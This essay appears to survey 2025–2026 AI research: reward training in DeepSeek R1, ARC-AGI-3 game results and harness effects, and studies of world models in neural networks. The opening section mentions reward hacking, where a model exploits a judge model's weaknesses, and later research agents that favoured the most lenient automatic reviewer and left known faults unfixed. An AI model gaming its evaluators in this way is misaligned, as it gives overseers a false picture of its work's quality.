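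### What if no program can check the answer?

DeepSeek found that reward training worked best where it could judge answers by fixed rules. For tasks like writing, it had to use another model as the judge. The model in training can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used the judge model's reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's final stage, and relied partly on imitating examples that people had annotated. It describes large-scale reward training on such tasks as an open problem.

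The two versions of R1 show that reward training can produce uneven results. R1-Zero, trained with rewards for mathematics, code and logic, scored 75.8% on a test of graduate-level science but only 24.7% on AlpacaEval, which gives models general requests and measures how often a language model acting as judge prefers the tested model's replies. The final R1, whose training added preference rewards and imitation, scored 71.5% on the science test and 87.6% on AlpacaEval. Its AlpacaEval score is hard to interpret because its preference rewards came from a similar kind of judge.

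Reasoning learned from mathematics might still help with questions that have no checkable answer. Hou and colleagues found encouraging improvement on other kinds of reasoning, but those tests also had definite answers. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) notes that most work on rewarding reasoning trains and tests models on checkable tasks, so there is less evidence about other tasks.

Such tests leave out open-ended research, for example. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a study in which agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results. The agents read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote everything up without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised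 the experimental design and thought the conclusions lacked support.

The agents checked their work with several automatic reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human reviewers later noticed. But the agents mostly failed to fix these faults, kept working on unpromising ideas and gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer. In Sutton's terms, they were worse at selective retention than at variation. Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers may have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, a proof checker would have rejected every faulty proof, and the agents couldn't have avoided this by switching to a more lenient checker.

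## Can language models work out games they have never seen?

In March 2026, every leading language model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions. By September, one model was finishing almost every level in fewer moves than a typical successful human player. Researchers disagree about how much of this change came from better reasoning, from practice on similar games, and from the software around the models.

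### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys and, in some games, click on a cell or undo a move. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Language models get a short prompt saying only that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes cd82, a game with a container, some paint and a picture in the top left corner. A player who tries the keys will find that one turns the container and another applies the paint. The player also has to guess that the picture is a target to copy, and notice that the direction of the container decides which side gets the paint. The solution is to turn the container the right way, then apply the paint. Eight of the 11 people who tried cd82 completed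 all six levels, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Two of the other three never got past level 2, so most of the difficulty seems to lie in working out what the game is about.

ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet started with Mike Knoop to run these tests, set up a small studio to make 135 such games. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games require only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go". They also tried to make each game unlike the others. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

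Anyone can play 25 of the games. The other 110 are private, harder and mostly based on different mechanics. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 of the private games and keeps the other 55 for a competition.

About ten members of the public tried each game in San Francisco. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. Of the 342 attempts ARC Prize lists for the public games, 145 (about 42%) were complete solutions. All ten players solved the easiest game, but only two of 14 solved one of the hardest.

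### Counting moves

Finishing a level earns only part of the credit, because the score also depends on the number of moves. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ moves and the model takes $a$, its score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If the baseline is 10 moves, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio heavily penalises blind trial and error. Only moves in the game count, so thinking does not lower the score. A model that beats the baseline can score slightly more than 100% on a level, but its score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%.

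Later levels count for more because they combine ideas from earlier ones. In a game with five levels, the fifth counts five times as much as the first, and a model that completes only the first three can score at most 6/15, or 40%. ARC Prize also stops an official run when the model has used five times the human number of moves on a level, so a model that needs more moves than that gets no points for the level.

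Quite different players can get the same total score. One might score 25% by finishing every level in twice the baseline number of moves, and another by playing a quarter of the games as efficiently as people do and completing no levels in the rest.

Scores from different dates also need to be compared with care, because the scoring has changed. The baseline was originally the second-best player on each level, but ARC Prize later changed it to the median player among those who completed the level. One reason was that, in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest solution however well someone played afterwards. ARC Prize estimated that its changes to the scoring raised scores by about half a percentage point, which is large relative to the first results, all of which were below 1%.

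### Why did the models fail at first?

On the revised scale, the best model at the launch in March was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%. Two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. To find out why, ARC Prize studied 160 of their runs on the public games. It wrote out a correct strategy for each game, had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

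The most common failure was to notice what a key did without working out what it was for. In cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply the paint. It never connected the two observations, and it scored 0%.

The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a game about sand or about flooding areas with colour, and ls20 as Breakout. It then used its moves to test rules that didn't apply. Earlier experience helps people learn a new game, but GPT-5.5's knowledge of Breakout hindered it because it kept acting on a superficial resemblance.

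Winning one level didn't always help a model with the next. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 moves, while wrongly treating a click as a way to teleport its character. The mistake didn't matter because the level was easy. The second level required the player to push objects and match shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets. Opus was a little like the CoinRun agent, whose habit of running to the right had worked on every level in its training.

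The two models made different kinds of mistake. Opus tended to settle on a theory quickly and act on it even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 often produced the right idea but then went back to considering others. The evidence about GPT-5.5 is less direct because its official runs didn't include its reasoning, so ARC Prize had to run it again in a mode that prompted it for explanations.

### Starting again after every move

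In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and two weeks later Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.2%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* raised the possibility that the low scores would prove temporary once models had better memories. OpenAI soon argued that memory was much of the problem, but blamed the harness, the software that passes a model its observations, stores its notes and carries out its moves.

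OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

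This makes the earlier diagnosis less certain. GPT-5.5 kept reopening questions it had already considered, as one would expect of a player that keeps forgetting its conclusions. But OpenAI didn't report a similar experiment with GPT-5.5, so these results don't show how much better it would have done.

ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of harnesses, because a developer who knows the games can build so much advice into the software that the score measures the developer's intelligence rather than the model's. The *ARC-AGI-3* report cites a harness from Duke University that let a model search its history by writing code. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. As an extreme demonstration, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

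OpenAI's settings are different because they contain no advice about the games and only preserve what the model has worked out for itself. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to make comparisons fair, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. That rule is sensible for ranking models, but it makes the test harsher than the one people faced, because the human players had no notepad but could still remember what they had worked out on earlier moves.

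### From 62.7% to 100%

ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, in both ways. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter" that preserves its reasoning and summarises long conversations, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Memory mattered far more than how hard Astra reasoned about each move. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with the provider adapter, well above its best result with the standard harness.

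ARC Prize published further results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the provider adapter, the first model to do so, and 70.3% with the standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%, so which company comes first depends on the harness. The table compares the two conditions.

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
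|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games only) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that doesn't list the harness used for each score. The table's score for Gemini 4 Argon matches the one Faisal gives for the provider adapter, so the Fable 5.2 score probably comes from a similar setup.

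Astra's 99.9% depended on both the model and the harness. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness, which explains the gap between Astra's two scores but not the improvement since July. GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker model, also had its reasoning preserved and scored only 38.3%, on games that were easier than the private ones. Scores on the standard harness rose sharply too.

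With the provider adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it did not succeed by trying everything. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even in games they eventually solved. Instead, the leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people. Astra's notes show some of how it planned. In a game with parts that change length, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to record a series of changes to two coloured mechanisms.

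Astra had never seen the private games before and worked out each one as it played, whereas the Atari agents often failed after small changes to the one game they had practised. But the 99.9% run cost about 340 dollars a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about 13 dollars for each game they attempted, plus a small bonus for each one they solved.

### Reasoning or practice?

ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead in July to stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 solved five public games that no model had solved before, four of them at least as efficiently as people. It also translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, which ARC Prize hadn't seen a model do before.

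But Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. It could have trained the model on many similar games without seeing the private ones. Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement, so outsiders can only look for indirect evidence.

ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, which gives some reason for suspicion. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on those puzzles, which use numbers to stand for colours, it didn't mention the name of the test or the code, but the model used the right colours in its reasoning. Deliberate practice would also be easy to arrange. As the *ARC-AGI-3* report explains, a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the reasoning that worked. The developer can repeat this for millions of puzzles, until an unseen one is no longer very new.

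Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games, helps test whether better play on ARC-AGI-3 carries over to other games. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with Anthropic's Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, although it led Anthropic's Fable models by about ten percentage points on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 also improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

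In one Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought these results were consistent with Opus 5 having trained on games of a certain type, but acknowledged that Witness couldn't show what training data Anthropic had used.

Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games despite being much worse overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly on Witness, though much less than on ARC-AGI-3. He expects progress on other interactive puzzles to resemble progress in programming, where models first mastered a few popular benchmarks and then became useful for a wider range of work.

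The two sides are closer than they first appeared, because both accept that Opus 5 got better at unfamiliar games in general. They disagree about how much of its lead on ARC-AGI-3 came from this. The Witness results suggest that practice on the format played a fairly large role, but they come from one small benchmark. They also concern a model that scored 30.2%, and Astra's much higher score could have a different explanation.

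The ARC Prize competition provides separate evidence that a system can score highly without being very general. Entrants build software specifically for these games, and the winning solutions can run without an internet connection. Faisal reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. This is slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the standard harness, although the competition uses a different set of private games and lets entrants design their own harness. The higher score is not a reason to think the winning program is as generally capable as GPT-6.2 Astra.

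A model's score on ARC-AGI-2, the previous set of puzzles, is also a poor predictor of its score on the games. In ARC Prize's table, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores a similar 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6% on the games. Different harnesses may account for some of this gap. Otherwise, either exploring a game takes abilities that solving a printed puzzle doesn't, or some developers have given their models much more practice at games, or quite possibly both.

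The results would still have value if a model had practised on similar games. AdA's long practice in XLand taught it to experiment in new XLand tasks. A language model trained on thousands of invented games might also learn a general method for exploring games, which would be more useful than memorised answers. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, all that practice would count against the model, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only the moves a player makes in the new game. A score of 100% therefore shows that a system learns these games quickly, but not how much earlier training it needed to do so.

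### Why doesn't ARC Prize call this general intelligence?

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove a system had this ability. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but points out that the games are small and closed. The same move in the same situation always has the same result, and every level has a definite solution that its designer knew in advance. Much of what people learn to do, such as running a business or bringing up a child, has neither feature.

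Critics could accuse ARC Prize of moving the goalposts, since it makes a harder test whenever models master the last one. Its technical report openly describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target. Models have also been mastering the tests faster. The first lasted from 2019 to 2024. *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, published by The Decoder, reports that ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, was effectively solved a year later. ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months, if we accept the scores with reasoning preserved.

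ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* similarly describes it as a test of open-ended innovation. ARC Prize is also considering how to measure whether AI systems can improve themselves.

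Invention will be harder to test than exploration. If the designers already know the answer, a model can succeed by finding their idea, much as it does now. Otherwise, they need another way to judge the model's answer. In mathematics, a proof checker can do this. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team gave the 2026 proofs as examples of what models can do once someone has stated a problem formally, so ARC-AGI-4 may have to concentrate on problems that nobody has stated so precisely. Many people would probably fail such a test too, and ARC Prize may therefore struggle to keep its rule that members of the public can solve every task.

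## Do these systems need a model of the world, and must it be built in?

To finish an ARC-AGI-3 level in few moves, a player has to predict what a key will do before pressing it. A system that can predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions, has a world model. Researchers have proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain the information in such a model. Researchers still disagree about whether imitation and score maximisation produce good world models, and about how much designers have to build in.

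Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that it can mean a video generator, a learned simulator or several other things. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires a world model to predict how the environment changes when someone intervenes in it. For example, a system may have learned that barometer readings fall before storms. If it expects a storm after someone turns the needle down by hand, it has a poor model of the weather.

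### What does the theorem prove?

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal model, because the world is its own best model. A robot that can see the room doesn't have to remember a map. DQN fits this view fairly well, since it learned how many points each button was worth without predicting the next screen.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that this approach has a limit. They assume a world with a finite number of situations, where each action in a given situation has one or more possible outcomes with fixed probabilities. The agent sees everything that matters and can get from any situation to any other. It receives goals such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher". On every goal with up to $n$ steps, its chance of success must be at least a fixed fraction of the best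 possible chance. Anyone who can give this agent goals and watch what it does can work out the outcome probabilities and use them to build a simulator of its world.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a hatch with probability $p$, which the observer doesn't know. The observer asks the agent to pull the lever ten times and achieve one of two results: the hatch opens at most $r$ times, or more than $r$ times. The agent must commit to one of them, and its actions show which it chose.

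If $p$ is 0.3, the hatch opens more than twice in 62% of attempts, so with $r = 2$ a perfect agent bets on "more than two". It opens at most three times in 65% of attempts, so with $r = 3$ the agent switches to "at most three". The observer can tell from the switch that $p$ lies between about a quarter and just over a third. More pulls narrow the range, and by repeating the procedure for every action in every situation, the observer gets the whole model without looking inside the agent.

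An imperfect agent may switch at slightly the wrong point, which makes the estimate $\hat p$ less accurate. Richens and colleagues proved that

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $\delta$ is the largest fraction by which the agent falls short of the best possible success rate. For $p = 0.3$, a perfect agent that can handle goals with 101 steps gives an estimate within 0.065. An agent that succeeds only 1% as often as the best possible one gives the same accuracy if it can manage that on goals with 10,001 steps. Even a poor agent must therefore contain a good model if its goals are long enough.

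The theorem does not cover agents whose goals all concern the very next moment. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can extract even rough probabilities from such an agent's behaviour, however well it performs. Suppose one lever opens the hatch 60% of the time and another 50%. An agent that only has to open the hatch with its next move will pull the first lever. It would do the same if the figures were 90% and 10%, so its behaviour shows which lever is better but not how often either one works.

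They also tried the method on agents that violated the theorem's assumptions. In a random world with 20 situations and five actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method's estimates were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem explains how DQN could play Atari games so well with so little understanding of them. DQN pursued a single goal, the score, so it didn't need a general model of Breakout. The altered versions of Breakout were also a different kind of test, because they changed the environment and kept the same goal. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to a changed environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one, because the agent must also know what causes what.

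"Contain" has a weak meaning here, though. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem without predicting anything. Richens and colleagues accept that they haven't shown that an agent uses its model to plan.

Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their world, act partly at random, or can achieve fewer goals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that the earlier proofs assume the agent is told its task. An agent that has to work out its task from experience, as players of ARC-AGI-3 do, must hold the information in memory.

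### A board that nobody described

The theorem applies to agents that pursue goals, but a pure imitator may have no goals of its own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested whether such a system would form a world model anyway. They trained a small language model on 20 million games of Othello, each recorded only as a list of randomly chosen legal moves. The model learned to predict the next move without seeing a board or the rules.

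In Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. To tell which moves are legal, a player has to know the current colour of each disc, which a list of the moves played so far doesn't include.

The network's top predicted move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A version trained on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves still made errors just 0.02% of the time in the full test, so the network hadn't just memorised games.

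Li and colleagues then trained a second, smaller network, called a probe, to read the contents of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe misread about 1.7% of squares, compared with roughly 26% when it read an untrained network. But a probe can find information that a network never uses. So Li and colleagues altered the first network's internal activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, while leaving the list of moves unchanged. If the network used the information the probe read, it should now predict the moves that would be legal with that disc's colour changed.

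It did. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones, compared with the 2.68 they would have averaged if the alteration had made no difference. The method worked just as well for boards that could never arise in a real game, which the network can't have memorised.

A simpler probe, which can only add up weighted activity, failed at first because Li and colleagues trained it to identify black and white discs. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that it works much better when trained to identify the discs of the player whose turn it is. This makes sense for a network that has to predict both players' moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard repeated the Othello work with seven language models and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

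Imitation can therefore produce a world model that nobody built in. However, it didn't train this network to use its model to win, because the players the network copied weren't trying to win.

### Does the taxi have a bad map, or is it lost?

Vafa, Chen and colleagues argued in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) that predicting legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. A version of Connect 4 could have seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, and continue until the board is full. A program that picked columns at random would make a legal move in over 99% of positions without keeping track of the board.

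Their main experiment used routes through Manhattan. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, such as "north, north-east, east". Some networks learned from shortest routes, others from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and others from random wandering. Nearly every turn the networks produced was legal, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible.

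Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map that a network's routes implied. Even for the network trained on random wandering, the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network made them, the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan. They concluded that the networks had incoherent maps.

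Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the network trained on random wandering. They could reliably read the taxi's position at 99.6% of intersections. In 200 tests, they changed the network's internal record of the taxi's position, and the network chose the correct turn for the new position 93% of the time. It never chose that turn without the change.

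The network suggested illegal turns because it mistook one intersection for another. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in overlapping patterns of activity, so when the signal for the true position grows weak, the pattern for a different intersection can become stronger, and the network then suggests a turn that would be legal there. This happened mostly on long rides that were still far from their destination, which were rare in training. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

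The results were different for the networks trained on shortest routes. The table compares the three kinds of training. To create the detours, Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the network's turns with randomly chosen legal ones.

| Training routes | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | Detours at 75% of turns | Intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could read reliably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
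| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 0% | 13% |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 96% | 52% | 0% | 17% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 99% | 74% | over 99% |

A driver who always takes the best route never shows what lies down the other streets. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where a network trained on random games coped almost perfectly with forced changes of move, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. In both cases, the random data set was also much larger, with 91 million random routes against 2.9 million shortest ones, so variety may not be the whole explanation. But if variety explains much of the difference, imitating experts could be a poor way to learn about the world, because experts avoid the situations in which a learner would find out most.

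Changing what the network has to predict also helps. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes training a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. Beckmann and colleagues found that this raised the network's score on their test of which street leads where from 82% to 95%, but hardly changed how well it handled detours.

### Kepler without Newton

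In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler showed that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on mass and distance, and the same law explains falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

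Vafa and colleagues trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new ones were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then gave it some examples of the force on a planet and trained it to predict the rest. A network that had learned Newton's law should have done this well, but this network's predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fit the predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. One of the formulas they found was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the right law every time.

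They also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying what the values represented. Most of the models' guesses at the missing values were poor, although all three had surely read Newton's law many times. This was a small test on models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about the best models now.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit network's failure partly to how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word. At the start of training, the network represented neighbouring intervals as no more alike than distant ones. It never fully learned which intervals were close together, so it could hardly discover a law that depends on distance.

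Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from its own small errors, and gave it only the last two positions, which are enough to work out where a planet is and how fast it is moving. With all three changes, they could read the force from the network's internal activity almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.999.

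When the network was given 100 past positions instead, it represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. It had learned Kepler's ellipses rather than Newton's law of force, and it predicted orbits better as a result. So training did little to push the original network towards Newton's law, just as it did little to make the Atari agents track the ball in Pong. Predicting undisturbed orbits never requires working out what would happen if something pushed the planet. An agent that had to steer spacecraft to many destinations would need to predict the effects of a push, and Richens and colleagues' theorem suggests that it would have to contain that information.

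### Lake and the ingredients of common sense

Lake, Ullman and colleagues argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) that AI systems need some of what young children have. This includes intuitive physics, such as the expectation that objects don't vanish or pass through one another, and intuitive psychology, the understanding that people act on their goals and beliefs. Lake and colleagues also wanted systems to build causal models of the world instead of only recognising patterns in it.

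Their main example was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo and must get inside before freezing. DQN was trained on about 924 hours of play and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player who had practised for two hours. Later versions came close to the human score, but they also needed hundreds of hours. A person who watches an expert play can guess what the expert is trying to do, and so needs much less practice.

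A person can also switch goals immediately, for example to losing as quickly as possible or touching every floe exactly once. DQN would have to train again for each goal. The theorem strengthens this 2016 example by showing that a player who can pursue many such goals must contain a model of the game.

Lake and colleagues would be wrong about the need for built-in knowledge if a system without it learned unfamiliar games as quickly as people do. GPT-6 Astra has more or less done this. On ARC-AGI-3, which relies on exactly the ideas they emphasised, it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on nearly every level. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, nobody programmed these ideas into it. Lake and colleagues did allow that intuitive psychology could arise without being built in. Their claim that systems need such knowledge has held up better than the claim that it must be built in.

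Their complaint about how much experience these systems need also still stands. Astra needed few moves in each new game, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A system that learned the same abilities from about as much experience as a child has would be much stronger evidence against the need for built-in knowledge.

### LeCun's planner

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, would build in the structure of a mind and let it learn most of the contents. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system with separate parts. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, $s_1$. A learned predictor, $f$, estimates the state that each action would lead to. A cost module, $C$, gives each state a number that is higher the worse the state is. Its basic drives are fixed, but it can learn to foresee future costs.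 A planner then looks for the actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ that minimise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_{t+1}), \qquad \text{where } s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

It takes the first of these actions, observes the result and plans again. The predictor works with abstract descriptions instead of pixels, because most details are unpredictable and don't matter. A driver needs to know whether the car ahead will brake, for example, but not how each leaf on a roadside tree will move.

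Meta tested part of this design in V-JEPA 2 (2025), which learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot arm recordings. It could then pick up and move objects in laboratories absent from its training data, by planning towards a picture of the desired result. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, which develops world models of this kind.

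LeCun also argued that language models can't reason reliably over long stretches, because each token carries some risk of error and the risks add up, as they do for an imitator on a long task. The 2026 proofs in mathematics are strong evidence against this, since a long proof fails if any essential step is wrong. The argument assumes a system can never correct itself, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero had already learned to recheck its work.

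His claim about the physical world has held up better. It would be in doubt if a system without a separate predictor and planner handled unfamiliar physical tasks as well as people do. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test this, because nothing moves between turns and every action has an exact result. SIMA 2's play in unfamiliar 3D games is a closer test, but SIMA 2 uses a keyboard and mouse in a simulated world, which is much easier than controlling a body in the real one.

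Richens and colleagues think their theorem favours designs like LeCun's. If a general agent has to learn a world model anyway, designers may as well train one directly and get the benefits of explicit planning. This is reasonable engineering advice, but the theorem applies to any agent that performs well enough, whether or not it has a separate module for the world model. A general agent without such a module would have learned its world model some other way.

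### Marcus and the need for symbols

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks need symbols as well, meaning explicit variables and rules that apply whatever values the variables take. One of his early examples is a network trained to copy binary numbers, but only even ones, such as 1010 and 0100. Given 1111, it outputs 1110. Every number in its training ended in 0, so the part of the network that produces the last digit learned only to output 0. A person would probably notice the rule "repeat what you see" and apply it to any digit. Marcus therefore favours hybrid systems that combine learning with the symbolic reasoning of older AI programs.

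The best evidence against Marcus would be a network that reliably applied rules to cases very unlike its training examples, without help from symbolic software. Language models now do much of what he doubted such networks could. Writing a new proof in a formal language takes thousands of exact operations on symbols, and the models that do this have no built-in variables of the kind he described.

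Marcus can reply that the complete systems are hybrids. A proof checker is a symbolic program, programming agents run code, and even Astra wrote symbolic notes to itself as it played. This is a fair defence of the view that difficult reasoning uses symbols. It gives less support to the view that designers must build symbols into the machine, because a model can learn from human writing to write symbols down and reason with them. His position would also become very hard to test if every network with access to a computer counted as a hybrid.

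The taxi network supports a weaker version of his concern. Its map was accurate, but it lost track of its position on long and unusual rides. A conventional navigation program stores each intersection separately, so overlapping codes could not cause it to confuse one corner with another.

### Does built-in knowledge lose in the end?

Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the best-known argument against building knowledge in. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Computing power keeps getting cheaper, but researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same amount, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a system. Sutton observes that researchers keep adding knowledge because it often brings quick improvements, but before long someone with far more computing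 power overtakes them with a simpler method.

Sutton's example from chess is Deep Blue. Many researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, and Sutton says they took it badly when Deep Blue won by massive search. Deep Blue is an awkward example because its engineers also supplied a great deal of chess knowledge, which is why Chollet gave it so little credit for intelligence. AlphaGo Zero is a better one, because it surpassed its predecessors without training on human games.

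Language models can be cited as evidence for either side. Nobody wrote rules of grammar or physics for them, and they improved enormously with more computing power, as Sutton's lesson would predict. But they learn from human writing, which is human knowledge in another form, and Sutton denies that they have world models.

The word "ultimately" makes the lesson hard to refute, since its defenders can always ask for more computing power. The lesson would be in doubt if some built-in structure kept or increased its advantage while computing power grew many times over. The orbit experiments are a small example. Liu and colleagues found that with 7,000 intervals, more data improved a network's representation of position less and less, while reducing the number of intervals to 128 improved it dramatically. Vafa and colleagues' network still represented position poorly after 20 billion tokens.

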